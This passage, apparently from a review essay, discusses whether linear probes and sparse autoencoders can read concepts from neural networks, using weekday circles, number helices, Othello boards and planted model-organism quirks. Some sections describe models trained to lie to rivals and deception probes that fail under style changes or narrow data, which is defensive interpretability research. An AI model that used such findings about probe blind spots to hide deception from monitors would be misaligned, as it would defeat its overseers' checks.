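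In the paper's next experiment, autoencoders learned to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the twelve month vectors formed a circle. The overlap between vectors was useful because the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". If every month appeared in a passage, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out. A purely linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in which months were present, although no two month vectors were perpendicular. As the number of dimensions increased, the month vectors became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer.

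The same concept can therefore form a circle in one network and separate directions in a wider one, even when both learn from the same data. This makes a circle weak evidence that months are inherently circular, although these small autoencoders don't show how much room a large language model has for months.

Circles can also arise from what a network has to compute. In the paper's modular addition task, each pair of numbers appears only once, so there are no useful correlations between numbers. The network still learns sine and cosine values, which form circles when plotted. In a similar experiment, a network learned to state the relative direction of pairs of US cities. A linear probe for the cities' coordinates explained 98% of the variance for cities it was not fitted on. Replacing everything outside the coordinate directions with its average reduced accuracy only from 98% to 93%, while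 removing the coordinates reduced it to 22%.

The paper uses "value-coding feature" for a quantity that a linear probe can read as a number, such as a latitude or a cosine. On this account, a circle is two value-coding features plotted together. Word statistics are enough to explain the calendar circles in language models, so only interventions can show whether a model also computes with those circles.

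### Number helices and rippled curves

Numbers provide a related case without a calendar. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that language models represent numbers as helices. A helix combines a circle with a straight axis. For a period of 10, we can write the position of a number *n* as

(*cn*, cos(2π*n*/10), sin(2π*n*/10))

where *c* sets how quickly the helix rises. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 are then directly above one another, while 3 and 4 are a tenth of a turn apart.

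A linear probe can read a number's size from the first coordinate. It can also tell from the other two whether the number ends in 3, because a straight line can separate one digit from the other nine on a circle. If the model stored only the size, along one direction, no linear classifier could identify the numbers from 0 to 99 that end in 3, since they are spread among numbers that don't. The multi-dimensional representation makes more distinctions linearly decodable in this case.

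Using several periods also helps a model tell neighbouring numbers apart. On a circle of period 100, the numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on a circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons in Llama that write to the period-2 circle, which records whether a sum is odd or even. When they switched off only these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

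The curve does not have to form a closed loop. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied a model that tracks how many characters it has written on a line and uses this count to decide when to start a new line. The counts lie along a rippled curve.

The theory by Karkada and colleagues gives a possible reason for such ripples. For an ordered scale that doesn't repeat, such as historical years, it again predicts a sum of waves, with slower waves having larger amplitudes. A plot of the two strongest directions shows a smooth open curve, and the faster waves appear as ripples when we add a third. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this pattern for years, both in word vectors and in the hidden states of a language model. But their theory concerns words that appear together in text, whereas the model has to compute a character count.

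### What a linear probe can read from a curve

These cases contradict the idea that every concept has a single direction. They are weaker evidence that linear probes can't detect some concepts, because each curve lies in a space of a few dimensions and its coordinates are weighted sums of the hidden state's components. For example, Engels and colleagues located the weekday circle with a linear map from the hidden state to the cosine and sine of each day's angle.

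Categories are easier to read with a linear probe when they lie on a circle than when they lie on a line. If the seven days lie on a straight line, a threshold can produce only 14 of the 128 possible yes-or-no labellings, whereas a straight line drawn across a circle of weekdays can produce 44. The threshold can separate Monday or Sunday from the other days, but it can't separate Wednesday. On the circle, each day is linearly separable from the rest.

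A concept's number on a scale is harder to read from a circle, because the scale has to jump from its last value back to its first. For a position in the year, counted from January to December, the best linear probe on the basic circle explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance. Each additional circle that goes around *n* times a year explains another 6/(π²*n*²).

| Circles available to the probe | Variance in the position that a linear probe explains |
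|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 10 | 94% |

These figures assume that every moment of the year is equally common and that noise doesn't hide the smaller circles. Karkada and colleagues proved a more general version for points on a line, a map or a higher-dimensional grid. The error shrinks more slowly when the concept has more dimensions.

The token at which researchers fit a probe can affect the result more than the shape of the concept does. In the web excerpts that Gupta and colleagues studied, the weekday was almost perfectly decodable at its own token from the earliest layers. This is an easy test, since each weekday is a different word. At later tokens, decoding from a fitted weekday subspace was near chance in most layers. Someone who probed only the end of a sentence might conclude that the model had stored the day nonlinearly, when it had mostly not carried the day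 forward to that token.

The search methods also affect which natural features researchers discover. PCA, sparse autoencoders and circular probes all look for structure in weighted sums of the hidden state. They can reveal a circle because its coordinates are linear, but they could miss an XOR or two numbers packed into one. We therefore can't use the known circles and helices to estimate how often models store natural concepts in a form that linear probes can't read.

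## What it shows when a linear probe fails

When a linear probe can't find a natural concept, the model may be storing the concept in a form that weighted sums can't recover. That would support the objection's claim that linear methods do worse on natural concepts than on planted ones because the two differ in form. But the score would be similarly low if researchers had fitted the probe to the wrong label or to data that were too narrow, or if the hidden state didn't contain the concept at all.

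### Sequences stored by magnitude

Small recurrent networks provide a well-tested case of nonlinear storage. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them in order. The hidden state after the last token has to hold the whole sequence. The vocabulary had 30 tokens, and the hidden states had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions. Networks of every size repeated at least 95% of sequences without error.

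The smallest networks gave each token a single direction and used magnitude to record its position. Csordás and colleagues also built a simplified version, in which each token's vector is 0.4 times as long as it would be one position earlier. Suppose the tokens A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sequence B, A, C then gives the hidden state

(0, 1, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.4, 1, 0.16)

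To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest entry, which is B, and subtracts B's vector. This leaves (0.4, 0, 0.16), so the next token is A. Subtracting 0.4 times A's vector leaves (0, 0, 0.16), so the last token is C. The earliest remaining token always has the largest entry, because all later tokens together contribute less than 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67 times as much as it does.

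No linear probe can detect from such hidden states whether the second token is A. The probe would have to score (B, A, C) higher than (A, B, C), which requires a larger weight for B than for A because the first position counts for more. It would also have to score (B, A, C) higher than (B, B, C), which requires a larger weight for A than for B.

In the trained networks with 64 dimensions, a linear probe for the whole sequence had an accuracy of 1%, and an MLP probe had 4%. Csordás and colleagues then designed a probe that repeatedly identifies the strongest token and subtracts its scaled vector, which reached 97%. A researcher who had compared only the linear and MLP probes would have found almost no gap and might have concluded that the sequence was missing from the hidden state.

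The researchers confirmed that the networks use this code by intervening on it. To replace one token with another, they added the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled according to the token's position. This produced the intended sequence 87% of the time in the 64-dimensional networks. When they didn't let the scale shrink with position, the success rate fell to 21%. They also tried to find a separate linear subspace for each position and swap its contents, but this almost never worked.

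Larger networks used linear codes. In networks with 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe was 99% accurate, and swapping the contents of one position's subspace always worked. Networks with 256 dimensions seemed to store pairs of neighbouring tokens in linear subspaces.

A shortage of dimensions doesn't fully explain the difference. Csordás and colleagues also trained 64-dimensional networks that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. Without that feedback, a network can't determine which token to subtract next. These networks still learned the task perfectly, and a linear probe reached 89% accuracy.

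All of these networks chose their output tokens through a linear readout. The loss required each token to be linearly decodable only when it was due, and the small networks kept later tokens in a nonlinear form until then. So training through a linear readout doesn't make everything in the hidden state linear.

It is unclear whether language models use magnitude in this way. The code suits a sequence that the network will read back in order, but not information that it may need in any order. Csordás and colleagues tested only recurrent networks, but they suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, since transformers must fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

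### Function vectors and answers that the logit lens misses

A study of function vectors offers more direct but weaker evidence about language models. Adding a function vector to a model's hidden state makes the model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) computed these vectors by averaging the hidden states for prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracting the average for prompts without examples. The study covered all 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

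Nadaf expected function vectors to fail wherever the logit lens couldn't decode the answer. In 10 of the 72 combinations, the function vector worked but the logit lens put the correct token among its top ten less than 10% of the time at every layer. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, adding the function vector gave 88% accuracy, while the logit lens never exceeded 6%.

Nadaf then tried two other decoders. The tuned lens, a logit lens with a learned correction for each layer, narrowly passed the 10% threshold in one of the ten cases. An MLP probe, trained on some input words and tested on others, passed in five, including that one. To pass, the MLP probe also had to beat a control probe with shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points.

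| Task and model | Logit lens | MLP probe | MLP probe's lead over its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of a word, Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 8% | 91% | 57 points |
| First letter of a word, Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) | 5% | 49% | 18 points |
| Category of a noun, Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 44% | 26 points |
| Capital of a country, Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 40% | 27 points |
| Capital of a country, Mistral 7B (instruction-tuned) | 6% | 12% | 11 points |

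Nadaf interprets these five cases as nonlinearly encoded information, but neither lens is a fitted linear probe. The logit lens has no weights of its own, and Nadaf's version of the tuned lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate before applying the unembedding. A linear probe can learn any direction, so it might have read the first letter from one that the unembedding doesn't use for letters. The main comparison doesn't include such a probe, so the MLP's success could come from training on the task rather than from its nonlinearity.

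In the other five cases, the MLP probe failed too. Three of them involve the typical colour of an object, for which the control was uninformative because a few colours account for most of the answers, so ten guesses usually include the right one. The MLP probe scored 82% to 88% on this task across the six models, while the control scored 88% to 99%. Given the control scores, Nadaf was right not to count the probe's scores as successes, but they don't show that the colour was absent either.

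The steering and decoding tests also measure different things. The decoders read hidden states to which Nadaf had not added the function vector, and the model may not have computed the answer there. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas the logit lens had to identify it as the next token. A model that starts its answer with another word could therefore pass the steering test and fail the logit lens test.

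### The Othello board relabelled

A linear probe can also fail because researchers fit it to the wrong distinction. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The model saw only the moves, not the board, and learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. To do this, it presumably had to keep track of the board.

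Li and colleagues fitted probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes' error fell to 1.7% at the best layer, although they did hardly better than the linear ones on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

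Their evidence was stronger than a gap between two probes alone, because the untrained network controlled for what a nonlinear probe could work out from just the moves. Even so, the gap disappeared in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) when they kept the same trained model but changed the labels to show whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

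| Labels | Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is mine and Black is about to move, or if it is yours and White is about to move. Colour is therefore an XOR-type combination of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute from those two features. An accuracy of 75% is about what a probe would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, and guessing would get half of the rest right, for a total of about 76%. The nonlinear probe could do better by combining ownership with turn.

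The model also uses the ownership directions. Nanda and colleagues added them to the hidden states to change a disc's owner, then checked the model's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 without the intervention to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear editing method that Li and colleagues had used.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found similarly high accuracies with ownership labels, and gave a reason to expect them. The rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own, so a model can predict legal moves without representing colour. Ownership was represented linearly, but researchers had first probed for colour.

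Experimenters know the label of a planted concept because they used it to train the model or to write the training data. For a natural concept, they have to guess which distinction the model makes, and a slightly wrong guess can make a linear concept look nonlinear. Linear probes could therefore score higher on planted concepts even if models stored planted and natural concepts in the same way.

### Truth probes that score below chance

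The right label can still be ambiguous if it coincides with another label in all of the probe's training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial so that the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

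Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only to conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the labels can't determine which one the probe learns to detect. In conversations with a rival, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the answer must add up to 1. If the probe has learned to detect the answer, it will rank the rival conversations in exactly the wrong order for the truth.

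Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes fitted only to ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. Probes fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 in all three training runs, so the model's hidden states still contained the true bit in a linearly decodable form when the first probe failed. Reversing the first probe would also have ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly, because its score was near 0 rather than 0.5.

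Besides changing the ambiguity, the mixed training data contained about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, and Jayabahu didn't test a probe fitted to an equally large set of ally conversations. A second experiment shows more directly that good performance on ally conversations doesn't predict performance on rival ones. Two probes for Llama 3.1 8B both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes' training data differed only in the wording of the system prompt.

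But a perfect score doesn't show that the model represents the bit as true, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may be reading a copy of it. Adding the probe's direction to the lying Gemma model's hidden states made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is also little evidence that the model uses this direction.

### Deception probes and writing style

Narrow training data can cause a similar failure even when labels don't coincide exactly. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, had four Gemma 3 models answer 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to give false answers. Linear probes on the last token of each answer distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in styles such as pirate talk, slang or sarcasm. For the largest model,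 with 27 billion parameters, the average AUROC over eight styles fell to 0.485, no better than guessing.

Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data seemed to solve the problem. On the other four styles, which the probe hadn't seen, the average AUROC was 0.979 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the probes failed because their training data was too narrow, not because larger models entangle deception with style.

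For the largest model, though, most of the improvement came from changing the layer, before Kumar added any styles. A probe trained only on neutral answers had an average AUROC of 0.485 on the four unseen styles at layer 27, used in the first experiment, and 0.921 at layer 34, used in the second. The added styles account for the remaining rise to 0.983. A probe can therefore seem to fail completely when the concept is easy to read a few layers later, even with the same training data.

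It is also uncertain whether these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes detected these examples about as well as confirmed lies, which suggests that they respond to the instruction to lie rather than to the lie itself.

Narrow training data may also explain why the sleeper-agent probe that Wen and colleagues adapted failed on their RLHF model.

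### A concept that the model has not yet computed

Even with the right label and suitable data, a probe can fail because the hidden state doesn't contain the concept. Jayabahu tested this with a version of the game that doesn't state the secret bit. For example, the prompt may say that queue P has 74 items, queue Q has 21, and the bit is 1 if P has fewer items than Q. The model has to infer that the bit is 0.

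In Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe fitted to both ally and rival conversations did no better than chance through layer 16, then improved until it ranked the test examples perfectly. When the prompt stated the bit, the same method could read it by layer 4. The simplest explanation is that the model works out the bit after layer 16, so researchers who probed only the early layers would be looking for something the model hadn't yet computed.

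A nonlinear probe might still have succeeded at layer 16. The bit is an XOR of which queue is longer and whether the rule uses "fewer" or "more". If the hidden state contains both inputs, a nonlinear probe can compute the bit from them before the model does. That result would look the same as finding a concept that the model stores nonlinearly.

### Why a stronger probe doesn't settle the question

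The more flexible a nonlinear probe is, the less its success shows about the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this for causal abstraction, a method of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables. They then take the part of a hidden state that supposedly holds a variable, copy it from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

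Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any network can match almost any algorithm perfectly. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible map can then act as a lookup table, assigning each hidden state whatever values the algorithm requires. The match is then due to the map, though researchers might attribute it to the network.

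This also happened in practice, on a task in which a language model must work out which of two named people a sentence refers to. Using a flexible nonlinear map, the researchers matched randomly initialised models to an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy, although those models had learned nothing. An intervention therefore does not protect against a false discovery if the map it uses is unrestricted.

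Nonlinear probes can still be informative despite the theorem, which concerns maps of unlimited complexity. Researchers can keep a probe small, test it on new inputs and compare it with a control. The nonlinear Othello probes had an error of about 25% on the untrained network, so their success on the trained one reflected something the model had learned. But they couldn't show whether the model had stored each disc's colour or only the information needed to compute it.

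Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps could become simpler as training progressed and still match the algorithm perfectly. A map's complexity is therefore informative in a way that its accuracy alone is not. But researchers have no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow, and a researcher who allows only linear maps has already assumed an answer to whether concepts are linear.

Researchers can limit this freedom by proposing a specific nonlinear code and testing only that. Csordás and colleagues noticed that the small networks gradually closed the gates that control how much of each new token enters the hidden state, and inferred that magnitude might record position. Their intervention was limited to one vector per token and a simple formula for how the scale changes with position. This gave it far less freedom than an unrestricted map, but it still worked where linear methods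 had failed. A similar success in a language model would be much better evidence that natural concepts are nonlinear than another failed linear probe.

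## What benchmarks built on planted concepts miss

A method that reliably finds planted concepts may still do worse on natural ones, as the objection's fifth premise claims. The most direct test would compare the same concept in two similar models, one that learned it in ordinary training and one in which experimenters planted it. The closest available evidence comes from studies that planted the same behaviour in several ways, some more like ordinary training than others, and compared how easily interpretability methods found it.

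### One behaviour, seven planting methods

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 model organisms from two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They planted three quirks (false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines) by training on example conversations, on synthetic documents, or on pairs of answers with DPO. They used each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, giving six methods. The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeated OLMo's original preference training with some answer pairs changed or added. These pairs made up less than 2.5% of the data, so the model learned the quirk as a small part of a broad training stage.

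The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. For example, the OLMo models favoured Italian food in about 12% of their answers about food, gave false facts in 28% of answers about cakes, and mentioned submarines in 77% of answers about the military. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which is a logit lens that corrects for how later layers change the hidden state.

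None of these methods is a linear probe fitted to labelled examples. The study therefore measures how easily an investigator can find a quirk, and provides little evidence about whether the quirk is linear.

Integrated DPO produced some of the least detectable quirks. Its oracle and steering scores were the lowest or second lowest in essentially every comparison, though Italian food was an exception under the logit lens. The researchers also tried distillation, in which they trained a student model, starting from the other base model, on an organism's answers. On average, the oracles identified the quirk much less often in students than in directly trained models. Quirks were even harder to detect in students of DPO-trained models than in the integrated DPO organisms.

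| How the model acquired its quirk | How often activation oracles identified it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Direct training with integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

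Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style, which affected the models trained on it. A student model is trained only on its teacher's answers, which are closer to ordinary model output.

A linear readout can't explain these differences, because every model in the study learned its quirk through one, its unembedding. The students also had the same kind of loss as the organisms trained directly on example conversations. Something else about the training, such as the style of the text or how narrowly it focused on the quirk, must have made some quirks easier to find.

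Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, it substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues found that even a little unrelated text weakened the traces of fine-tuning, but their mixed models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain some of the effect.

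Submarine organisms trained on fully synthetic data were also generally harder to interpret than those trained on rewritten examples from existing datasets, although both groups mentioned submarines equally often. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the results. However, the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to find in any case.

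Most of the successful searches compared an organism with the model it came from. The oracles did about equally well on all versions of the Italian-food quirk when they had only the organism's hidden states, but their scores varied widely when they had the comparison. Their prompts had nothing to do with the quirk, so these tests mainly detect a trace that fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text. A natural concept such as sarcasm varies from text to text, and a deployed model may have no suitable predecessor to compare it with.

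A supervised probe would need a label that varies within the organism. One option is whether the coming answer will favour Italian food, which happens only about one time in eight. This would be a better label than whether the prompt is about food, which the original model surely represents already. Researchers could fit linear and nonlinear probes for the Italian-food label on food prompts in each version of the organism, to test whether the planting methods also differ in how linearly the model represents its upcoming choice.

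### Realistic organisms and the logit lens

If artificial training makes quirks easy to find, organisms that stay closer to the original model should be harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found the opposite for one method. They proposed four measures of how realistic an organism is:

- its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
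- the quality of its conversation on MT-Bench, as graded by another language model
- how well a language model can tell its written-out reasoning from the original model's
- how many of the words decoded from the difference between the two models' hidden states relate to the planted behaviour.

They applied these measures to 19 of the OLMo organisms and repeated the searches with the logit lens and activation oracles. They subtracted each quirk's average before ranking the organisms, to keep differences between quirks from affecting the results.

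| Search method | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Logit lens on the organism alone | 0.76 |
| Logit lens on the difference from the original model | 0.16 |
| Activation oracle on the organism alone | −0.31 |
| Activation oracle on the difference from the original model | −0.08 |

Only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The same logit lens scores also rose with conversation quality (0.61) and with how closely the organism's reasoning resembled the original model's (0.58).

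Most of the correlation between MMLU and logit lens scores comes from the difference between DPO and ordinary fine-tuning. If we pick one organism of each kind at random and measure its scores relative to the average for its quirk, the DPO organism has the higher MMLU score 90% of the time and the higher logit lens score 96% of the time. The correlation therefore doesn't show that preserving a model's knowledge makes its quirk more legible.

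The logit lens scores were also very small. In the submarine organisms trained with DPO, words that a judge considered relevant had a combined probability of 0.07% to 0.09%, compared with 0.016% in the other two. The most frequent of these words in the middle layer was "/sub", which could come from a web address. Others included "ships" and "defenders". The list has no entry for the original model. If the original model also gives these words some probability, an organism that stays close to it would score well with or without the quirk.

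Wang and colleagues found a more convincing case in Pando, a collection of models that use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. They retrained 80 of these models with DPO. One of them decided mainly by brand and, before retraining, usually rejected BMWs. For the BMWs it rejected, the logit lens ranked "BMW" about 23rd on average among the words it returned. After retraining, the average rank was about 8th. An AI investigator given these words then predicted the model's decisions with 76% accuracy, up from 56%.

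The same collection shows how a benchmark can produce a misleading correlation. Before retraining, investigators did better on models with higher MMLU scores. But an investigator with no access to the models, which saw only ten examples of each model's decisions, also did better on those models, and their general knowledge couldn't have helped it.

The difficulty of the hidden rules explained the correlations. A simple rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage to the model's other abilities. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for how well a rule based on a single attribute could imitate each hidden rule, none of the correlations remained significant. The retraining comparison avoids this problem because the rule stays the same.

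Wang and colleagues trained a third set of organisms, versions of Llama 3.1 8B that give biased answers to medical questions, and kept 163 that showed their bias reliably. Among models with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens detected more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it detected less in those that were better at conversation (−0.40). More realistic organisms are therefore not consistently easier or harder to read.

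### How planting affects other concepts

Planting can also change how well a linear probe reads concepts that the experimenters didn't intend to change. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planting behaviours such as self-promotion with synthetic documents. The usual way is to fine-tune the finished chat model. The alternative, which the paper calls grafting, is to fine-tune the model from before chat training and add the resulting weight change to the finished chat model.

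Linear probes were fitted to distinguish true from false factual statements, then applied to statements that something exists. Some statements were about real things, such as penicillin, and others about invented ones, such as a drug called tavoxidine. The table shows how much higher the average probability of truth that the probes assigned was for real things than for invented ones.

| Model | Before planting | Usual fine-tuning | Grafting |
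|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 30.0 points | 9.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.6 points | 11.1 points | 20.7 points |

Planting reduced the separation in both models, and the usual fine-tuning reduced it more than grafting did. If artificial linearity extended to related concepts, we would expect the reverse. But the probes may have correctly detected a change in what the models treated as true. Qwen gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before planting, 18% after grafting and 53% after the usual fine-tuning.

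Nutter and colleagues also took probes fitted to the original models and tested them on the models with planted concepts. On Qwen, the AUROC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.75 with grafting and to 0.65 with the usual method. On Llama, it barely fell with either. The methods are easier to compare fairly on Qwen, because on Llama grafting produced much weaker planted behaviours than the usual method did (42.5 against 74.6 on a 100-point scale).

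A model organism therefore differs from the original model in more than the planted concept. If a probe for another concept does badly on the model organism, researchers should check whether the same probe works on the original model.

### What a perfect probe score leaves out

A probe's score can be correct and still omit facts an investigator needs, such as how a concept's values relate to each other. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced in order around a circle of radius 1, Tuesday is 0.87 from Wednesday and 1.95 from Friday. If the days are instead unit vectors in six dimensions, all equally far apart, both distances are 1.53. A linear probe for "Is it Tuesday?" has an AUROC of 1 in both cases.

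The two arrangements could lead to different behaviour. A small error is most likely to turn Tuesday into Monday or Wednesday if the days lie on a circle, but could turn it into any other day if they are equally far apart. Benchmarks whose planted concepts are all yes-or-no can't reveal this difference, because two values have no order and only one distance between them.

A good probe also isn't necessarily a good steering direction. In the earlier example, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (1, 1), but the probes that read their strengths exactly are (1, −1) and (0, 1).

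If we steer by adding the cat probe's weights to the example text's hidden state, the state changes from (5, 3) to (6, 2). The cat strength rises from 2 to 4, as we wanted, but the happy strength falls from 3 to 2. Adding the cat vector (1, 0) instead would have raised only the cat strength. We can't detect this side effect from the probe's perfect score.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found such side effects in language models. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar, with known labels for tense, voice (active or passive), sentiment and subject area. They read these concepts from two ordinary pretrained models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, using linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

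Most features of the sparse autoencoders were sensitive to only one concept, but steering the feature most closely associated with a concept often affected several others too. Steering one feature hardly altered the effect of steering another. The cat example shows how each steering vector can shift several concepts while the effects of two vectors still add up.

This design also avoids the objection to planted concepts, because the researchers knew the labels without training the models on them. Each linear probe was accurate on its own concept and close to chance on the others, so linear methods can work well on at least some natural concepts. But tense and voice are often visible in a single word, which makes them easier cases than insincerity or deception.

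A probe may also find a direction that the model doesn't use. In Jayabahu's game, adding the direction of a perfect truth probe made almost none of a lying model's answers truthful. Interventions are easier to judge on planted behaviours, because experimenters know how the model should behave if an intervention works. A benchmark that reports only AUROC leaves out this test.

### When every concept is a direction

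An unsupervised method may miss a concept that a supervised probe detects almost perfectly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests this with artificial hidden states in which every concept is linear by construction. Each of its 16,384 concepts has its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. A hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector. About 34 concepts are present at a time. Some are more likely to occur together, and some require a broader concept, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

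The researchers trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on 200 million of these vectors. They measured how well each learned feature detected its best-matching concept with the F1 score. This combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best sparse autoencoders reached about 0.88, while linear probes fitted to the true labels of the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974. So when a sparse autoencoder fails to find a natural concept, that is not good evidence that the concept is nonlinear.

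The probes also show that AUROC can make detection of rare concepts look better than it is. Their AUROC averaged 0.9999, but they missed about 3% of the cases in which a concept was present, and about 2% of their detections were wrong.

The sparse autoencoders had a harder task because they had no labels and only 4,096 features to represent four times as many concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this shortage of features is realistic, since language models probably also have more concepts than any sparse autoencoder has features. Part of the gap may come from the shortage rather than the learning method.

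How well a method reconstructed hidden states was also a poor guide to whether it found the right concepts. One kind of sparse autoencoder, which picks its features one after another, had the best reconstructions but was poor at finding concepts. Increasing the overlap between the directions improved its reconstructions but made its features worse, because it used the overlap to fit the vectors more closely.

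Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. A sparse autoencoder that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model, but success doesn't show whether it can recover curved features, which the benchmark doesn't include. Similarly, failure on a model organism suggests that a method will fail on real models only if the planted concepts are easier to find than natural ones. Planted quirks can also be very hard to find, as in the distilled students, so a method that fails on them might still work on some natural concepts.

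Artificial data also let researchers test the benchmark's own measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 sparse autoencoders on the same data, and added three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one. The perfect one contains the true directions of the first 4,096 concepts and returns their exact strengths. A sound measure should rank it above the damaged ones. Benchmarks built on model organisms rarely have a perfect answer like this, because experimenters know which behaviour they planted but not how the model represents it.

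### Curved features in pieces

Curved features are a problem for sparse autoencoders even when supervised linear probes can read their coordinates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways a sparse autoencoder can represent such a feature. In the paper, a "manifold" is a curve or surface on which the hidden states for a concept lie.

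In the best case, called capture, a small fixed group of features covers the whole space that contains the curve. For the weekday circle, three vectors pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees would be enough. Tuesday, at about 51 degrees, is 1.07 times the first vector plus 0.90 times the second. None of the three features stands for a particular day, but together they preserve the circle.

The sparse autoencoder can instead split the curve into pieces, with a separate feature for each day, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. In a third case, called dilution, many overlapping features respond to each point, and no small group of them accounts for the whole curve.

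One experiment tested when sparse autoencoders capture, shatter or dilute shapes, using artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. The autoencoders came closest to capturing the shapes when about four features were active at once. They shattered the shapes when fewer features were active and diluted them when many more were.

They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on hidden states from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Rebuilding the known curves took many more features than the curves had dimensions, which suggests dilution. When the concept was the calendar year, some features responded to the final digit, so they became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. When it was the weekday, individual features responded most strongly to particular days.

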